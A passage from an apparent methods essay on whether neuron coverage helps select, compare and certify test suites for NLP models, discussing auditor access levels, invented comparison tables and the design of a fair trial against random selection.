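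By these definitions, Sekhon and colleagues' simpler measure, COVER, needs only grey-box access. Mask neuron coverage needs more access because training the masks requires backpropagating gradients through the model. The masks made little difference to the filtered failure rates, so a tester negotiating with a developer could omit the masks and ask only for activations.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and that their choice of inputs biases what they find. Auditors with white-box access can use gradients to search for inputs that break a model, fine-tune it to bring out abilities that its developer tried to remove, and study what it represents internally. For example, an auditor who worries that a chatbot adjusts its answers to a user's politics can only collect examples if they have black-box access. With white-box access,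 they can also train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the chatbot's activations. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot does not make such adjustments than examples alone could provide.

These are good reasons for access to a model's internals, but not for coverage scores, which do not appear in Casper and colleagues' tables of auditing techniques. An auditor with that access would probably do better to start with the other methods. A gradient, for example, shows which change to an input is likely to cause a failure, while a coverage score shows only how many bins a suite has reached. The general case for access still helps coverage, because once auditors can record activations for other purposes, measuring coverage takes little extra work.

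Developers can also give auditors access without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that run an auditor's code on the developer's servers and return the results. Coverage suits this arrangement because the auditor needs only a score or a list of cases to keep. A tester without such an interface could measure coverage on an open model and run the selected cases on the closed one. Attackers have similarly developed prompts on open models that worked against GPT-4 and Claude 2. An experiment would still have to settle whether cases that are redundant for one model are also redundant for another.

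Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have black-box access at a minimum, partly because the same audit then works on different systems and does not need updating when a developer changes how it trains a model. They accept that black-box audits have blind spots and sometimes need additional information. To decide how much, they suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor states a claim, chooses how often a wrong verdict is tolerable, and works out what evidence would be enough. On this approach, an auditor who requests activations needs a specific justification, such as proof that coverage allows an equally reliable verdict with fewer cases.

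### When each model gets its own suite

A test suite filtered with one model's activations depends on that model. Ribeiro and colleagues designed CheckList so that different teams could share tests and use them to compare models. Filtering the suite separately for each model can make the comparison invalid, as in this invented example with two models, P and Q.

| Case | P's result | P's filter | Q's result | Q's filter |
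|---|---|---|---|---|
| I didn't love the food | Pass | Keep | Pass | Keep |
| I didn't love the flight | Pass | Keep | Pass | Drop |
| I never liked the crew | Fail | Keep | Pass | Drop |
| I never liked the seat | Fail | Drop | Pass | Drop |
| I can't say I enjoyed the menu | Fail | Drop | Fail | Keep |
| I can't say I enjoyed the lounge | Pass | Drop | Fail | Keep |

On the full suite, P fails three of six cases (50%) and Q fails two (33%). On their own filtered suites, P fails one of three (33%) and Q fails two of three (67%), so Q, the better model on the full suite, now looks worse. Running both models on the five cases that either filter kept would test them on the same cases again, but each would fail two of the five, so the difference between them would disappear.

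Sekhon and colleagues' results for tweets with an added negative phrase show a similar pattern. On the full suite, BERT failed 6.8% of cases and RoBERTa 29.6%. With the mask-based filter at each model's best threshold, the failure rates were 99.3% for BERT and 36.7% for RoBERTa. Averaged over the ten thresholds, they were 19.2% and 23.2%, which kept the models in the same order as the full suite but reduced the gap from 23 points to four.

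This objection matters less to a team debugging a single model, as long as it keeps the full suite for comparisons. But the team will face the same problem when it retrains the model. If it filters the cases again, a change in the failure rate could come from the new model or from the new selection. If it keeps the old selection, it will be testing the new model on cases chosen using the old model's activations.

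### Four uses

Coverage could fail at one job and still be useful for another, because different uses depend on different premises.

Dropping redundant cases depends on all four premises. It also has the closest alternatives, since a tester can instead remove near copies by comparing their wording, or keep a few cases for each word in a slot. It may also save little work when a template supplies the labels. It is most promising for suites where a person has to read each answer and similar wording does not reliably indicate similar behaviour.

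Sekhon and colleagues also point out that testers using CheckList have no way to know how many cases they need. A fixed coverage target would not solve this, because some criteria reach their maximum on ordinary texts while others stay far below it. A tester could instead track coverage and stop adding words to a template once the last hundred cases have barely increased it. That might be a sensible rule for a single template, but it cannot show that the whole suite is complete. Coverage would also level off for a suite containing only negation tests, even though that suite never tests whether the model handles text about changes over time.

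Guiding test generation is the least demanding use of coverage. The program only needs a hint about which sentence to edit next, and a bad hint wastes some computing time but does not remove a useful test. The first premise does not matter here because there may be no existing suite to shorten. Comparability also matters less, because the tester can save the generated cases and run them on every model. A weak link between new activity and new faults could be enough if the guided program finds more faults than a random one in the same computing time.

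Certifying quality requires the strongest version of the third premise, because other people will take a high score to mean that few faults remain. The aviation standard DO-178B sets a precedent by requiring full coverage on MC/DC, the stricter code criterion, for the most critical aircraft software. Inozemtseva and Holmes doubt that even this requirement necessarily improves quality. Neuron coverage would be a worse basis for a certificate because a developer could raise the score by adding misspelled copies of existing tests.

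### A fair trial

To test whether coverage helps shorten a suite, researchers would need to compare it with other ways of choosing cases and count the distinct faults each method finds. In the following example, a suite of 1,500 cases exposes three faults, and the tester can keep 100 of the cases.

| Fault | Cases that reveal it | Chance that 100 random cases reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | Over 99.9% |
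| B | 15 | 65% |
| C | 3 | 19% |

Random selection finds 1.83 of the three faults on average, the sum of the chances of finding each one, and coverage has to beat that number. The failure rate would be a misleading score. The full suite has 168 failures, or 11.2%, and almost all of them come from fault A. An ideal filter might keep one failing case for each fault and 97 cases that pass, which would find all three faults but lower the failure rate to 3%. If failures are often near copies of each other, a filter that removes redundancy should sometimes lower the failure rate, but Sekhon and colleagues counted a higher rate as success.

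The trial should include at least three ways of selecting test cases: at random, by variety of text, and by coverage. Researchers could measure variety with sentence embeddings. A second random method, which draws equally from each template and slot word, would be a stronger baseline and would take almost no extra work. All the methods should choose from the same pool of cases at several suite sizes, and researchers should run any filter that depends on order with many random orderings.

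Two test sets of the same size can require different amounts of effort. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring effort directly, for example as running time or the budget for generating tests, because the number of tests is an unreliable measure of it. Suppose a reviewer has 120 minutes and needs one minute per case. If setting up coverage takes 20 of those minutes, the fair comparison is between 100 cases chosen by coverage and 120 chosen at random. With 120 random cases, the expected number of faults in the example rises from 1.83 to about 1.94.

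Researchers also need to know which faults exist. They could plant some with known causes by fine-tuning a model to mishandle a particular phrase. They could find others by running the full suite and grouping the failures by slot. The grouping should not use the activations or embeddings that the selection methods rely on, since this could favour one of the methods. Several faults should be rare, because every method will find the common ones.

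The researchers should choose the coverage threshold on one set of tests and report results on another, so that they cannot pick the best of ten thresholds after seeing the results. They should also select test cases using one version of a model and count the faults those cases reveal in the next version, since a shorter suite is most useful when a team reruns it after each change.
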